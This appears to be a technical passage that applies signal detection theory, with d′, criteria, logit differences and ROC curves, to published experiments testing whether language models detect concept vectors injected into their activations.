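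In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers took this gap as evidence that Qwen had "direct access" to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation after running more prompts. The prompt about the other model was much longer, because it included the transcript. When they put the question about Qwen itself into an equally long prompt, the early layers again produced few reports, so the length had caused much of the gap.

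They also wrote a short prompt about another model, called Chat, which had its own speaker label. With this prompt, Qwen reported injections in Chat much more often than it had with the long prompt, but often still significantly less than in itself. This supports some form of direct access, but the researchers are less confident than before because the result depends heavily on wording and on a speaker label that Qwen had probably never seen.

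A yes about another model isn't necessarily a sign of bias, either. Qwen might detect that something is wrong without knowing what or where, and attribute the disturbance to Chat because the user asked about an injection in Chat. It might likewise attribute a strange internal state to having hands. In that case, subtracting these yeses would remove some real detection along with the bias. Controls that closely resemble the detection question remove more of the bias but are also more likely to overcorrect, so an experimenter can report results with both close and distant controls to show the range.

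### Crossing injection with question

All the experiments above need the same four measurements: a detection question and a control question, each asked with and without an injection. Let b be the baseline yes–no logit difference on the detection question and b′ the baseline on the control. Let s be the shift the injection causes on any question, and D the extra shift from detection.

| | Detection question | Control question |
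|---|---|---|
| No injection | b | b′ |
| Injection | b + s + D | b′ + s |

The injection moves the detection question by s + D and the control question by s. Subtracting the second shift from the first leaves D:

D = (shift on the detection question) − (shift on the control question)

Statisticians call this difference of differences an interaction. It removes both the yes-shift caused by the injection and any constant preference for a word, which is part of b and b′. For Llama-3.1-8B at the setting with 97.3% adjusted accuracy, the uncorrected sensitivity is 3.19 logits and the interaction is 3.19 − 3.22 = −0.03 logits.

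An experimenter who has only yes-or-no answers can compute a d′ for each question and subtract the control's, but this has two problems that logits avoid. The result is less precise, because it includes the sampling error of four rates instead of two. In Lindsey's side experiment, d′ had a standard error of about 0.27. If a control question were measured as precisely, the difference between the two d′ values would have a standard error of 0.38, and a 95% interval would extend 0.75 either way. The difference also can't be computed when the control question never gets a yes, because both its z-scores are then infinite.

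The interaction equals D only if the injection pushes the answers to both questions by the same amount in logits. Confusion doesn't do this, because it moves a firm answer further than a hesitant one. For example, if an injection removes 30% of every logit difference and the model detects nothing, a detection question at −4 moves up by 1.2 and a control question at −12 moves up by 3.6. The interaction is then −2.4, which could hide a real detection signal of the same size. With a control question at −1, the interaction would be +0.9, and the experimenter would report a false detection.

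The 14-model experiment that reversed the injection question also included the direct version and measured this interaction for each model. The average was +0.013 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to +0.16. But the individual models were far from zero, with interactions of +4.14 in Qwen-1.7B, +3.27 in Llama-3B, −2.79 in OLMo-7B and −2.83 in Qwen-32B. The near-perfect match in Llama-3.1-8B is therefore not typical of open-weight models, and an average near zero does not show that none of them detect injections.

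The negative values can't come from detection, so something else must differ between the questions. The same experiment suggests that it is the baselines. Questions with a firm "no" baseline moved strongly toward "yes", and those with a firm "yes" baseline moved toward "no", as Godet's explanation predicts. Some of the positive interactions could have the same cause. The experiment also averaged over all seven layers and five strengths, so it could have missed detection that occurs only at a few settings. Vogel objected in particular that the vector stayed active during the answer. In Qwen3-235B, at least, this seems to matter little for the yes-or-no answer, because detection rates hardly changed when *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* stopped the injection at the end of the user's message.

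Experimenters can reduce the baseline problem by choosing control questions whose logit differences without an injection are close to that of the detection question. They can also use many control questions with a wide range of baselines, plot each question's shift against its baseline, and fit a line. The line shows how far the injection should move a question with a given baseline. If the model detects injections, the detection question should lie clearly above the line, and the spread of the control questions around the line shows how unusual its position is. With 20 control questions, the sample size for this comparison is 20, even if experimenters run thousands of trials.

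Even with matched baselines, the interaction removes only the part of the push toward yes that affects both questions equally. For example, an injection could weaken a trained habit of denying inner states. The model would then say yes more often to "Do you detect an injected thought?" but not to "Does 1+1=3?", and the whole difference would look like detection. The question about hands controls for part of this effect, because it also asks the model to claim an inner state. But a model may deny having hands for different reasons than it denies having thoughts, so the experimenter would also need to change the habit of denial directly and measure how hits and false alarms change.

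## Trained reluctance to report a detection

Post-training often teaches a model to deny that it has thoughts or feelings. If this habit acts like a constant preference for "no", it affects only the criterion, and weakening the habit should raise both hits and false alarms.

Two findings suggest that training may make models reluctant to report detections. The Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied usually denied injections even though its middle layers carried a signal of them, and Lindsey found that results across Claude models varied with post-training strategy. A direct test has to change this reluctance and measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

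### Weakening refusal in Gemma3-27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a test of this kind on the assistant version of Gemma3-27B. The researchers suspected that training the model to refuse harmful requests also teaches it to deny inner states. They therefore suppressed its activity along the direction in which its activations shift when it is about to refuse. They used an injection strength of 2 instead of the usual 4 because the altered model's replies became garbled at higher strengths.

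The hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The paper concludes that refusal had been suppressing true detection and that the model can detect more than it normally reports.

The altered model has a d′ of 1.81 and a criterion of 0.55. The original model's d′ depends on its true false-alarm rate, which cannot be determined from an observed rate of zero.

| True false-alarm rate before the change | d′ before | c before | Change in d′ |
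|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.78 | +0.72 |
| 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.91 | +0.47 |
| 0.12% | 1.81 | 2.14 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 2.48 | 2.48 | −0.67 |

If the original model raised a false alarm about once in 850 trials, weakening refusal lowered the criterion without changing sensitivity. Sensitivity rose if the original false alarm rate was higher than that, and fell if it was lower. The criterion fell by more than one standard deviation in every row, so the finding that it fell is secure under the Gaussian model.

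The paper reports 100 injection trials per concept but doesn't give the number of no-injection trials behind either false-alarm rate. The 7.3% rate can't come from exactly 100 trials, which would give a whole percentage. Ruling out a true rate of 0.12% would take about 2,600 trials without a false alarm. A model with that rate would still produce no false alarms in 1,000 trials 31% of the time. The logistic version is easier to test because it gives equal sensitivity at an original rate of 0.54%, which about 560 trials without a false alarm would rule out.

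A pure criterion shift would support part of the paper's claim. The original model's evidence would already have been as good as the altered model's, with a strict criterion keeping most of it out of the answers, but weakening refusal would not have made the model better at distinguishing injections from their absence. Either way, the altered model's answers are more useful, because its accuracy is 78% if half the trials include an injection, compared with 55% for the original.

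The extra reports were correct about the concept about as often as the original ones (37% compared with 43%). This doesn't show that detection caused the extra reports, because Gemma3-27B named the right concept 57.7% of the time at strength 4 even when the researchers supplied the "yes" at the start of its reply.

The experiment also suggests that injections do more than weaken the habit of denial. If that were all they did, suppressing the habit beforehand should have made the rates of reported detection with and without an injection converge, but they stayed more than 50 percentage points apart. The concept vectors also have little to do with refusal. Their main direction of variation nearly matches the difference between easily detected and rarely detected concepts, and it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. But the model may have other habits of denial that suppressing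 this one didn't affect.

A general shift of 3.1 logits toward "yes" could still produce the altered model's two rates. Ruling this out would require testing the altered model separately on control questions, because its answers to them may also have moved closer to "yes".

### Other models and other ways to reduce denial

The researchers repeated the test with a simpler version of the change on Gemma3-27B and four other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model's largest gain in H − F across many combinations of layer and strength ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 in Gemma3-27B, but OLMo's average gain at strength 2 was negligible. Suppressing a random direction by the same amount gave no improvement at most settings, so the gains depend on which direction is suppressed.

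The random-direction control doesn't separate criterion from sensitivity, since a random direction wouldn't be expected to change either. Each setting also had only 10 no-injection trials. If each trial is scored yes or no, zero false alarms in 10 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the same five models on about 1,000 pairs of replies per condition, using the preference method that had produced detection in OLMo. In one condition, the better reply affirmed inner states and the worse one denied them. In another, the better reply claimed only a functional counterpart, which plays the role of a feeling but isn't felt as a human would feel it. At strength 2, training on functional counterparts improved H − F in all five models, and training on direct affirmation improved it in four. Hits rose while false alarms stayed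 near zero.

Training the models to write with more emotion raised false alarms sharply, but training them to hedge had no effect. The content of the replies therefore matters more than their tone. Hits can rise while false alarms stay near zero without any gain in sensitivity. With d′ fixed at 1.81, relaxing the criterion from 2.14 to 1.4 would raise the hit rate from 11% to 31% and the false-alarm rate only from 0.1% to 1.1%.

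### Gates and evidence carriers

To find out how Gemma3-27B reaches its answer, the researchers used a tool that breaks part of each layer's computation into features, each active on a recognisable kind of text. They ranked the features by how strongly each pushes the answer toward "no" and called the top 200 "gates". The most important gate, in layer 45 of 62, becomes less active as injections get stronger. In ordinary text, it is active around emphatic refusals such as "a strict no-no".

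Features called evidence carriers switch the gates off. There are hundreds of thousands of them, concentrated in the layers just after the injection, and they become steadily more active as the injection gets stronger. Some are specific to a concept, such as a geology feature that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal changes of direction in a text. When the researchers removed the carriers' contribution during an injection, the main gate's activity roughly doubled.

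Holding the gates at their no-injection level during injections cut the hit rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their activity from injection trials into trials without an injection made the model report a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The same interventions on the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had almost no effect. In this model, an injection therefore seems to lead to a "yes" mainly by suppressing the "no" response.

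The carriers resemble evidence, and the gates' resting activity resembles a criterion. Let g₀ be the gates' push toward "no" when nothing has been injected, e the evidence from the carriers, w the strength of its effect on the gates, and b everything else that affects the answer. While the gates are still active, the yes–no logit difference is roughly

L = b − (g₀ − we) = (b − g₀) + we

Raising g₀ lowers L equally on both kinds of trial, as a stricter criterion would. The term *we* is present only when the carriers respond to something.

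The analogy fails because a gate's activity on each trial combines g₀ with the evidence. Holding the gates at rest during injections stopped the evidence from reaching the answer, which lowers sensitivity rather than making the criterion stricter. Doing the same on no-injection trials would change nothing, because the gates are already at rest.

Once the carriers have fully silenced a gate, more evidence also has no further effect through it, whereas evidence in signal detection theory has no upper limit. This limit may matter less for rarely detected concepts such as "monuments", because their carriers silence the main gate less completely.

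The paper argues that this circuit is hard to reconcile with a general push toward "yes". Its evidence is strong against the simplest version, in which some concept vectors happen to point toward "yes". If so, reversing such a vector would push the answer toward "no". The researchers took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. The model reported a thought both times in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected concepts.

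This test would not rule out a push toward "yes" that works through the gates, because the main gate becomes less active whichever way the vector points. The gates are active around many kinds of "no", and their behaviour in ordinary text shows no special connection to injected thoughts. If an injection also suppresses them when the model is asked whether 1+1=3, this circuit could be causing the shift toward "yes" that injections produce. The researchers measured the gates at the end of the detection prompt. Measuring them on control questions with a similar baseline would show whether the circuit is specific to detection.

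Weakening refusal left the gates' pattern intact, so Gemma3-27B has at least two separate sources of reluctance. However, some carriers became less closely related to detection in the altered model. The researchers suggest that other routes for evidence may have opened, which would change sensitivity as well as the criterion. A commenter on the blog version of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* described a similar arrangement for refusals in 12 other models, but with the opposite default, since the controlling component stays inactive until a harmful request arrives.

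### One vector trained on labelled examples

Labelled examples teach a model which trials include an injection, which suppressing refusal doesn't do. The researchers trained a single vector that they added to Gemma3-27B's activations on every trial, with or without an injection. They used 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts. In half of the examples, they injected a concept and the target answer was a "yes" that named it. In the other half, they injected nothing and the target was "no".

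On 100 concepts outside the training set, the vector raised the hit rate by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. The paper says that the vector "lowers the threshold for accurate self-report", which describes a change of criterion. If the rest of the model were linear, a constant vector could only change the criterion, because it would add the same amount to the yes–no logit difference on every trial. The vector contains a component that promotes "yes" in general, and the main gate is less active when the vector is present.

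A criterion shift large enough to explain the whole gain would multiply the odds of a "yes" by at least 48 and, in the logistic version, would multiply the odds of a false alarm by the same factor. A false-alarm rate of 0.06% would then rise to about 3%, and a test with 100 no-injection trials could still record no false alarms. If 1,000 such trials produced none, the original rate would need to have been below about 0.006%. The paper gives the number of new concepts but not the number of no-injection trials, so the published rates don't establish whether the gain came from a criterion shift or from greater sensitivity.

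Sensitivity may well have risen too. The training penalised false alarms as well as misses. Because the model isn't linear, a constant vector can increase the effect of the same evidence, for example by bringing a gate close to its switching point.

Any gain was narrow. The researchers also tested, on 1,900 examples, whether the model could tell replies it had written from replies someone else had inserted. With a hit defined as recognising an inserted reply, the vector lowered the hit rate from 36.3% to 16.1% and the false-alarm rate from 5.6% to 3.1%. d′ fell from 1.24 to 0.88 and the criterion rose from 0.97 to 1.43, so the model became less sensitive on this task and more inclined to claim any reply as its own. A general improvement in the model's access to its own states should have raised sensitivity here too.

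### Models fine-tuned to detect injections

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, retrained the models more extensively. They fine-tuned seven open-weight assistants on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The training examples whose correct answer was "no" included clean trials and random noise vectors. No fine-tuned model raised a false alarm in 125 clean trials, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%. The last column gives a lower bound on d′ based on that rate.

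| Model | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | Lowest d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 3.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 1.8 |

Small models can therefore become good detectors, although the two 7-billion-parameter models differed widely in how well they detected injections. The zero false-alarm rate in the table did not hold in every setup. In a side test of Gemma 2 9B at the same layer, 4% to 6% of clean trials produced a false alarm. When Rivera and Africa trained and tested that model with injections at a quarter of its depth, it reported a detection on every clean trial.

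The best evidence that training changed more than the criterion comes from tests with other kinds of vectors. Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors for Gemma 2 9B by several methods and scaled them to the same length. The model detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, and at most 9% of those that didn't. A looser criterion alone should have made the model say yes more often to all of them, so training appears to have taught it to recognise one family of directions.

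Gemma 2 9B also answered yes to only 6% of random noise vectors. Those answers are false alarms if the question is whether someone injected a concept, and the d′ between concepts and noise is then about 2.9. If the question is whether anyone altered the activations at all, the other 94% are misses, and the model does badly.

The criterion probably moved as well. After training to detect injections, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any injection, up from 1%. The training had weakened refusal, and weakening refusal in Gemma3-27B was enough to make it answer yes much more often.

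In the training task from *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, the model has to name which of ten sentences received the injection, so a tendency to say yes can't help. Training raised the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%, which is a gain in sensitivity to where the injection is. When trained on random noise vectors instead, the model reached only 14.9%, which again suggests that such training teaches a model to recognise concept vectors in particular.

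The paper also reports that the ability carried over to an untrained task, choosing which of two sentences received the stronger injection. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is weak evidence of transfer because guessing gives 50%. Some transfer is still likely, because the model reached 100% at its best settings.

### What a trained detector implies about the untrained model

An injection always leaves a trace in the activations, because the experimenter puts it there. Rivera and Africa work out how well an ideal detector could use that trace. Suppose that activations at the injection site vary between prompts according to a bell curve in many dimensions, with covariance matrix Σ. A detector that knows the vector v and the usual activations for the prompt then has a sensitivity of

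d′ = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

This d′ grows in proportion to the injection strength α, and it is larger when v points in a direction in which activations normally vary little. The formula uses the activations and the vector but not the model's answers, so it gives the same d′ whether a model reports every injection or none.

The trained Gemma 2 9B only roughly follows the formula. It detected 56% of injections at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. With a fixed criterion and a d′ proportional to strength, those rates imply about 29% at strength 0.5, but the model detected none. It seems to ignore weak injections that it would sometimes report if it followed the formula.

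High accuracy after training therefore shows that the information was available and that the model could learn to use it, but not that the untrained model was already using it. Before training, the Llama model with 1 billion parameters never located injections with more than 15.4% accuracy at any layer or strength, so its later accuracy is no reason to think it had a hidden ability beforehand. The versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters reached 100% at their best settings before training, which is direct evidence that they could already locate injections.

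Rivera and Africa compared the internal computations of the trained and untrained versions of Gemma 2 9B. In the trained model, the effects of different injected vectors gradually turn toward one shared direction over the later layers, and that direction leads to a report of detection. The untrained model also transforms injected vectors in a regular way, which a simple formula predicts almost as well as it does for the trained model. But inserting the untrained model's predicted result into the trained model did not trigger a report. They conclude that training redirected an existing computation toward reporting a detection.

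## Detection signals that do not reach the answer

A model can carry evidence of an injection in its middle layers and still answer "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for such evidence in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, by measuring the probability of "yes" at the output and at the layers before it.

### An injection that ends before the question

Each trial opens with a user message describing the experiment and a prewritten assistant reply, an empty pair of brackets. On injection trials, the experimenters add a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processes these two messages. They then remove the vector and append the question and the start of the answer, "The answer is". They record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token rather than sampling one. The text is the same with and without an injection, so any difference in those probabilities must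 come from what the model stored while processing the opening messages.

With the plainest prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. An experimenter who sampled answers would need about 40,000 trials with the injection and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The full study used 24 prompts, which combined six background options with four ways of describing the injection. It tested each prompt with nine concepts, such as cats, fear and programming, and ten random seeds.

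| Description | What the user claims | What the user asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Concepts are injected into activations | An injected thought in the previous message |
| False | The model's weights were fine-tuned toward a concept | Fine-tuning that favours a concept |
| Vague | An undisclosed method makes a concept more salient | A concept that seems salient right now |
| Poetic | Concepts can echo through processing | Anything that echoes or lingers |

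One background option was no document. Another was a document that argued that language models can introspect, explained how information from earlier text reaches later computation, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The other four were meaningless filler of the same length, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about gardening, and a history of introspection in psychology.

The accurate description contradicts itself. On every trial, the user says that half the trials include an injection, but then says that a concept has been injected into this message and the next. A model that accepted the second statement would always answer yes, so a false alarm here may only mean that the model accepted what the user said. The contradiction can't create a difference between trials with and without an injection, but it makes the false-alarm rates hard to compare with those from Lindsey's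 prompt.

### What the document changed

With the accurate description, adding the introspection document raised both rates, but the hit rate rose far more.

| Document | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Introspection document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

If the document had only relaxed the criterion, d′ would have stayed at 0.13, and a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would have come with a hit rate of about 1.1%. The observed hit rate was 39.9%, so under the equal-variance model, the document must also have raised sensitivity.

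Because the published rates are rounded, the first d′ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.27. Even a d′ of 0.27 would predict a hit rate of only 1.6%.

The rates are also averages of probabilities over concepts, so a few easily detected concepts could dominate them. The criterion explanation fails even in that case. In the logistic version, a criterion shift multiplies the odds of "yes" by the same factor for every concept. Based on the false-alarm rates, that factor is about four, so a criterion shift could not have raised the average hit rate above 1.2%, however the concepts differed. Like any pooled d′, though, the value of 2.15 is less meaningful than a d′ for a single concept.

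Unequal variances alone are an implausible explanation for the result. If sensitivity did not change, the evidence would have to vary about five times less on injection trials than on other trials, but changing the concept between injection trials should make the evidence vary more.

A more serious problem is that the experimenters inject the vector throughout the opening message, including the document, so a longer document means a longer injection. The rise in d′ could come from this larger stimulus rather than from what the document explains.

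The filler text helps separate the effect of length from that of content. The paper's first author, writing as vgel, had already published results for single concepts in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*. The table shows the results for "cat". Its last column gives the change in the yes–no logit difference, which is the better measure of sensitivity for a fixed prompt and vector.

| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with "cat" injected | d′ | c | Shift in logits |
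|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.15% | 0.52% | 0.41 | 2.76 | 1.3 |
| Filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% | 1.81 | 2.63 | 5.4 |
| Introspection document | 0.76% | 53.1% | 2.51 | 1.18 | 5.0 |
| Same document, wrong location given | 3.3% | 22.3% | 1.07 | 1.30 | 2.1 |

vgel compared the 4% for filler with the 53% for the real document and concluded that length was not the only cause. That is right about the answers, but on the logit scale the filler increased sensitivity slightly more than the document did. The filler's hit rate was low because the model started from a much firmer "no". For this concept, extra length seems to account for most of the gain in sensitivity, while the document's content mainly relaxed the criterion.

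The Gaussian d′ is still 0.7 higher with the document than with the filler, and confusion could have inflated the filler's shift because it moves a firm "no" further than a weak one. The comparison also covers only one concept at one strength. But giving the wrong location more than halved the shift without changing the length much, which suggests that content can affect sensitivity too.

The choice of layers also matters. In a later test, vgel searched for the range of layers that gave the strongest response to "cat" and chose 18 to 33. For "bread", which played no part in the search, the probability of "yes" with the introspection document rose from 20% to 73%, and d′ rose from 1.6 to 3.1. But with the vector at these layers, the model no longer talked about cats or bread when asked what it was thinking about. Detection therefore doesn't seem to require an injection strong enough to change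 the topic.

### Other prompts and two larger models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues score each prompt by accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. With the accurate description, accuracy ranged from 42% to 70% across the documents. An accuracy of 42% means injections lowered the probability of "yes" by 16 points, and a criterion shift can't cause that drop in the equal-variance model.

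The vague description did better, with accuracies of 68% to 84%. The researchers suggest that it may avoid triggering a trained denial, or that a question about what is prominent is closer to what the model represents. The question is also easier, because if the concept of bread is unusually active, "yes, some concept seems salient" is a truthful answer even if the model hasn't detected any interference. Under the false description, nobody fine-tuned the weights, so the literal answer is always no, but a "yes" still counts as a hit.

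The team ran smaller versions of the experiment, with three seeds, on two 80-layer models. Qwen2.5-72B resembled the smaller Qwen model in that adding a document to the accurate description raised its accuracy, from 55% to between 79% and 94%. The introspection document did not stand out from the others, as expected if the benefit came mainly from length. The model's highest accuracy, 96.6%, came from the false description combined with the poetic document. An accuracy of 55% is possible with a d′ as low as 0.25, but 79% requires at least 1.6, so adding any of the documents probably raised sensitivity.

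In Llama-3.3-70B, the introspection document made things worse. With the accurate description and no document, injections raised the probability of "yes" by 50.5 points, which implies a d′ of at least 1.4. With the document, the false-alarm rate reached 97% and accuracy fell to 37.9%. Those two figures imply a hit rate of about 73%, so

d′ = z(0.73) − z(0.97) = −1.3

The criterion of −1.2 was very liberal. The model may have relied on the document and the user's statement that a concept had been injected. That would explain the false alarms, but not why injections made "yes" less likely. Confusion could explain the drop, because it weakens a firm "yes" as well as a firm "no". It explains the result without the document less well, because confusion can't make a model that firmly answers "no" switch to "yes" more than 50% of the time, and the hit rate there was at least 50.5%.

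A prompt that improves detection in one model can therefore ruin it in another. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean the probability of a "yes" under injection (the hit rate), regardless of the false-alarm rate. In the 32-billion-parameter model, prompts with a higher hit rate also tended to reveal more about which concept was present (a correlation of 0.68). Part of that correlation could reflect a laxer criterion for answering "yes", and neither larger model showed a significant correlation.

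### Reading a provisional answer from each layer

The logit lens is a way to estimate what a model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. Normally, only the output of the last layer goes through the final step that turns activations into token scores. The logit lens applies that step to the residual stream at any layer. If h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, N is the model's final normalisation, and u_yes and u_no are the output directions for the two words, the provisional yes–no logit difference is

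L_ℓ = (u_yes − u_no) · N(h_ℓ)

At the last layer, this is the logit difference that determines the answer. At earlier layers, a positive value means the activations already lean toward "yes". Because early layers may favour another form of the word, vgel added up the probabilities of several variants, including the Chinese character for "yes".

Although the injection ended at layer 42, the probability of "yes" began to rise only around layer 46. It formed two humps. The first, between layers 46 and 52, appeared only with strong injections and a long prompt. The second ran from layer 52 to about layer 61 and appeared under every condition, though it was lower when nothing had been injected. In the last two layers, the probability of "yes" fell sharply in all cases.

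In a forum post about an earlier version of the study with 16 prompts, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that accuracy peaked at layers 60 to 62, approaching 100% under the best prompts. The best accuracy at this model's output was 84%. The full study found the same drop in the late layers across its prompts.

These readings assume that middle layers encode "yes" and "no" in the same directions as the last layer, which is often wrong. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seemed to work, a model's representation of a feature could drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate translation for each layer, and its predictions usually converge smoothly on the final output. Applying it to the injection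 trials would show whether the sharp drop remains. If it disappears, the drop may be an artefact of reading the late layers with the wrong directions.

### A constant push toward "no" or a loss of separation

If the drop is real, the last layers might subtract the same amount from the yes–no logit difference on every trial, which changes only the criterion, or they might shrink the gap between injection and no-injection trials, which lowers sensitivity. The table starts from a model with logit differences of +2 with an injection and −2 without one, and applies each change separately and then both together.

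| Change in the last layers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Gap in logits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 12% | 4 | 88% |
| Subtract 4 | 12% | 0.2% | 4 | 56% |
| Shrink to a quarter | 62% | 38% | 1 | 62% |
| Shrink, then subtract 4 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1 | 51% |

Accuracy falls in every case, and it falls further when the model loses no sensitivity than when the gap shrinks to a quarter of its original size. The drop in accuracy after layer 62 therefore doesn't by itself show that the model lost information.

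If the last layers only subtract a fixed amount from the signal, an experimenter can recover all of it by setting a lower threshold on the output logits. Shrinking the signal makes hits and false alarms harder to separate in sampled answers. A lower sampling temperature would reverse this if the last layers only rescaled the logits, but nothing at the output can restore information that those layers removed.

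The data fit a mixture of shrinkage and a general push toward "no". The fall in "yes" answers on trials without an injection suggests the general push. Shrinkage alone would move the rate of "yes" on those trials toward 50%, but it ended at 0.2% when the model was given the accurate description and no document.

Subtraction alone doesn't fit well either. In a separate task, the researchers injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to identify it by its number in a shuffled list. Information about the concept also peaked around layers 60 to 62 and dropped in the last two layers. A push against the word "yes" would not affect a choice between numbers, so the last layers seem to weaken more than one kind of answer. They could still be lowering the model's confidence without changing which number ranks highest.

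The size of the gap is a second, weaker piece of evidence. An accuracy of 98% requires a gap of at least 7.8 logits, but the gap at the output with the introspection document was 4.4. If that prompt was among those that came close to 100%, its gap shrank by more than 40%. However, the logit lens may exaggerate gaps at some layers, so logits at layers 62 and 64 may not be comparable. Measuring the yes–no logit difference separately for injection and no-injection trials, with a lens fitted to each layer, would show how much of the drop came from subtraction and how much from shrinkage.

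Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes but tested none of them. Post-training may discourage claims about inner states. Pretraining may teach the model that AI assistants don't introspect. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. They consider the gate features in Gemma3-27B a plausible counterpart, since those also promote "no" by default, but they did not look for such features in Qwen or intervene on its late layers.

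### Raised evidence on trials answered "no"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. They selected trials in which they had injected one of Lindsey's 50 concepts and the model had coherently denied detecting a thought. At each layer, they divided the probability of "yes" by the probability of "no" and compared this ratio with the ratio on trials without an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher on the injection trials, a difference of 2.3 to 6.9 logits. The ratio fell back in the late layers.

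An appendix reports a much larger difference, a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹² throughout the model, for what appear to be the same trials. The two ranges are hard to reconcile, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Signal detection theory predicts higher evidence on misses than on correct rejections for any observer with some sensitivity, because a miss is a trial on which the evidence was present but fell short of the threshold. With a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1, for example, the average difference is about 1.3 standard deviations. Higher evidence on misses therefore doesn't by itself show that anything suppressed a detection. The late fall suggests suppression, but it raises the same question as in the smaller Qwen model, whether the trials moved down together or closer to each other.

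The vector also remained active while these models answered, so it was part of the residual stream that the lens read. If it happened to point toward "yes", it could have raised the ratio directly. This is less likely because injections mostly failed to raise the ratio on the control questions, although that comparison used ten concepts per model instead of 50.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the vector before the question, but their results are still open to an objection that Lederman and Mahowald raise about the concept-naming task. The effects of an injection may persist in the stored activations, where an experimenter can read them, without the model recognising that anything happened. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and their own results illustrate it. Yes-or-no detection was at chance on the prompts that revealed most about the concept.

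The objection is weaker for the yes-or-no readings. A lingering trace of "bread" should make the model more likely to mention bread, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model more likely to answer "yes" to a question about injected thoughts. A general disturbance could persist and have that effect, so the comparison with control questions matters here too.

A reading from a middle layer measures how well the experimenter can separate the trials using the model's activations. It is evidence of a hidden detection only if the model uses the same signal when it answers. To test that, an experimenter could block the drop in this signal in the later layers and check whether hits rise by more than a looser criterion would predict. Weakening refusal in Gemma3-27B came close to such a test, but there were too few false alarms beforehand to distinguish higher sensitivity from a looser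 criterion.

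## ROC curves from graded answers

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the hit rate at every false-alarm rate, so researchers can compare two models or two prompts whose criteria differ. To draw one, they need a graded score for each trial, such as the yes–no logit difference, instead of a bare yes or no.

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is one point on a curve of unknown shape, and a wrong guess about the shape can reverse a comparison. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two imaginary people who study 1,000 objects and then try to recognise them among 1,000 new ones. Tim recognises 900 of the old objects but also claims to have seen 500 of the new ones. John recognises 800 and wrongly claims 150. These rates give Tim a d′ of 1.28 and John 1.88, and H − F is also higher for John. But the example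 also specifies how strong each memory is. If Tim claims only objects that feel fairly familiar, he gets 850 hits and 100 false alarms, which beats John on both counts and gives a d′ of 2.32. Tim's memory is the same in both cases, and his curve lies above John's at every false-alarm rate.

### A curve from ten trials

Suppose an experimenter records these yes–no logit differences:

- Injection trials: +1.2, −0.5, −1.8, −2.6, −4.1
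- No-injection trials: −2.1, −3.0, −3.7, −4.5, −5.2

At temperature 0, the model answers yes when the difference is above zero, which gives one hit and no false alarms. The experimenter can apply lower thresholds to the same ten numbers and recount the hits and false alarms at each one.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| −2.0 | 60% | 0% |
| −2.8 | 80% | 20% |
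| −4.0 | 80% | 60% |
| −4.3 | 100% | 60% |
| −6.0 | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. If injections made no difference, the curve would follow the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

The area under the curve, AUROC, is the chance that a random injection trial scores above a random no-injection trial, with ties counting as half. The five injection trials and five no-injection trials form 25 pairs, and the injection trial scores higher in 21 of them, so AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. Ten trials are very few, and if the injections had no effect, about one in 21 random orderings would still give an AUROC at least this high.

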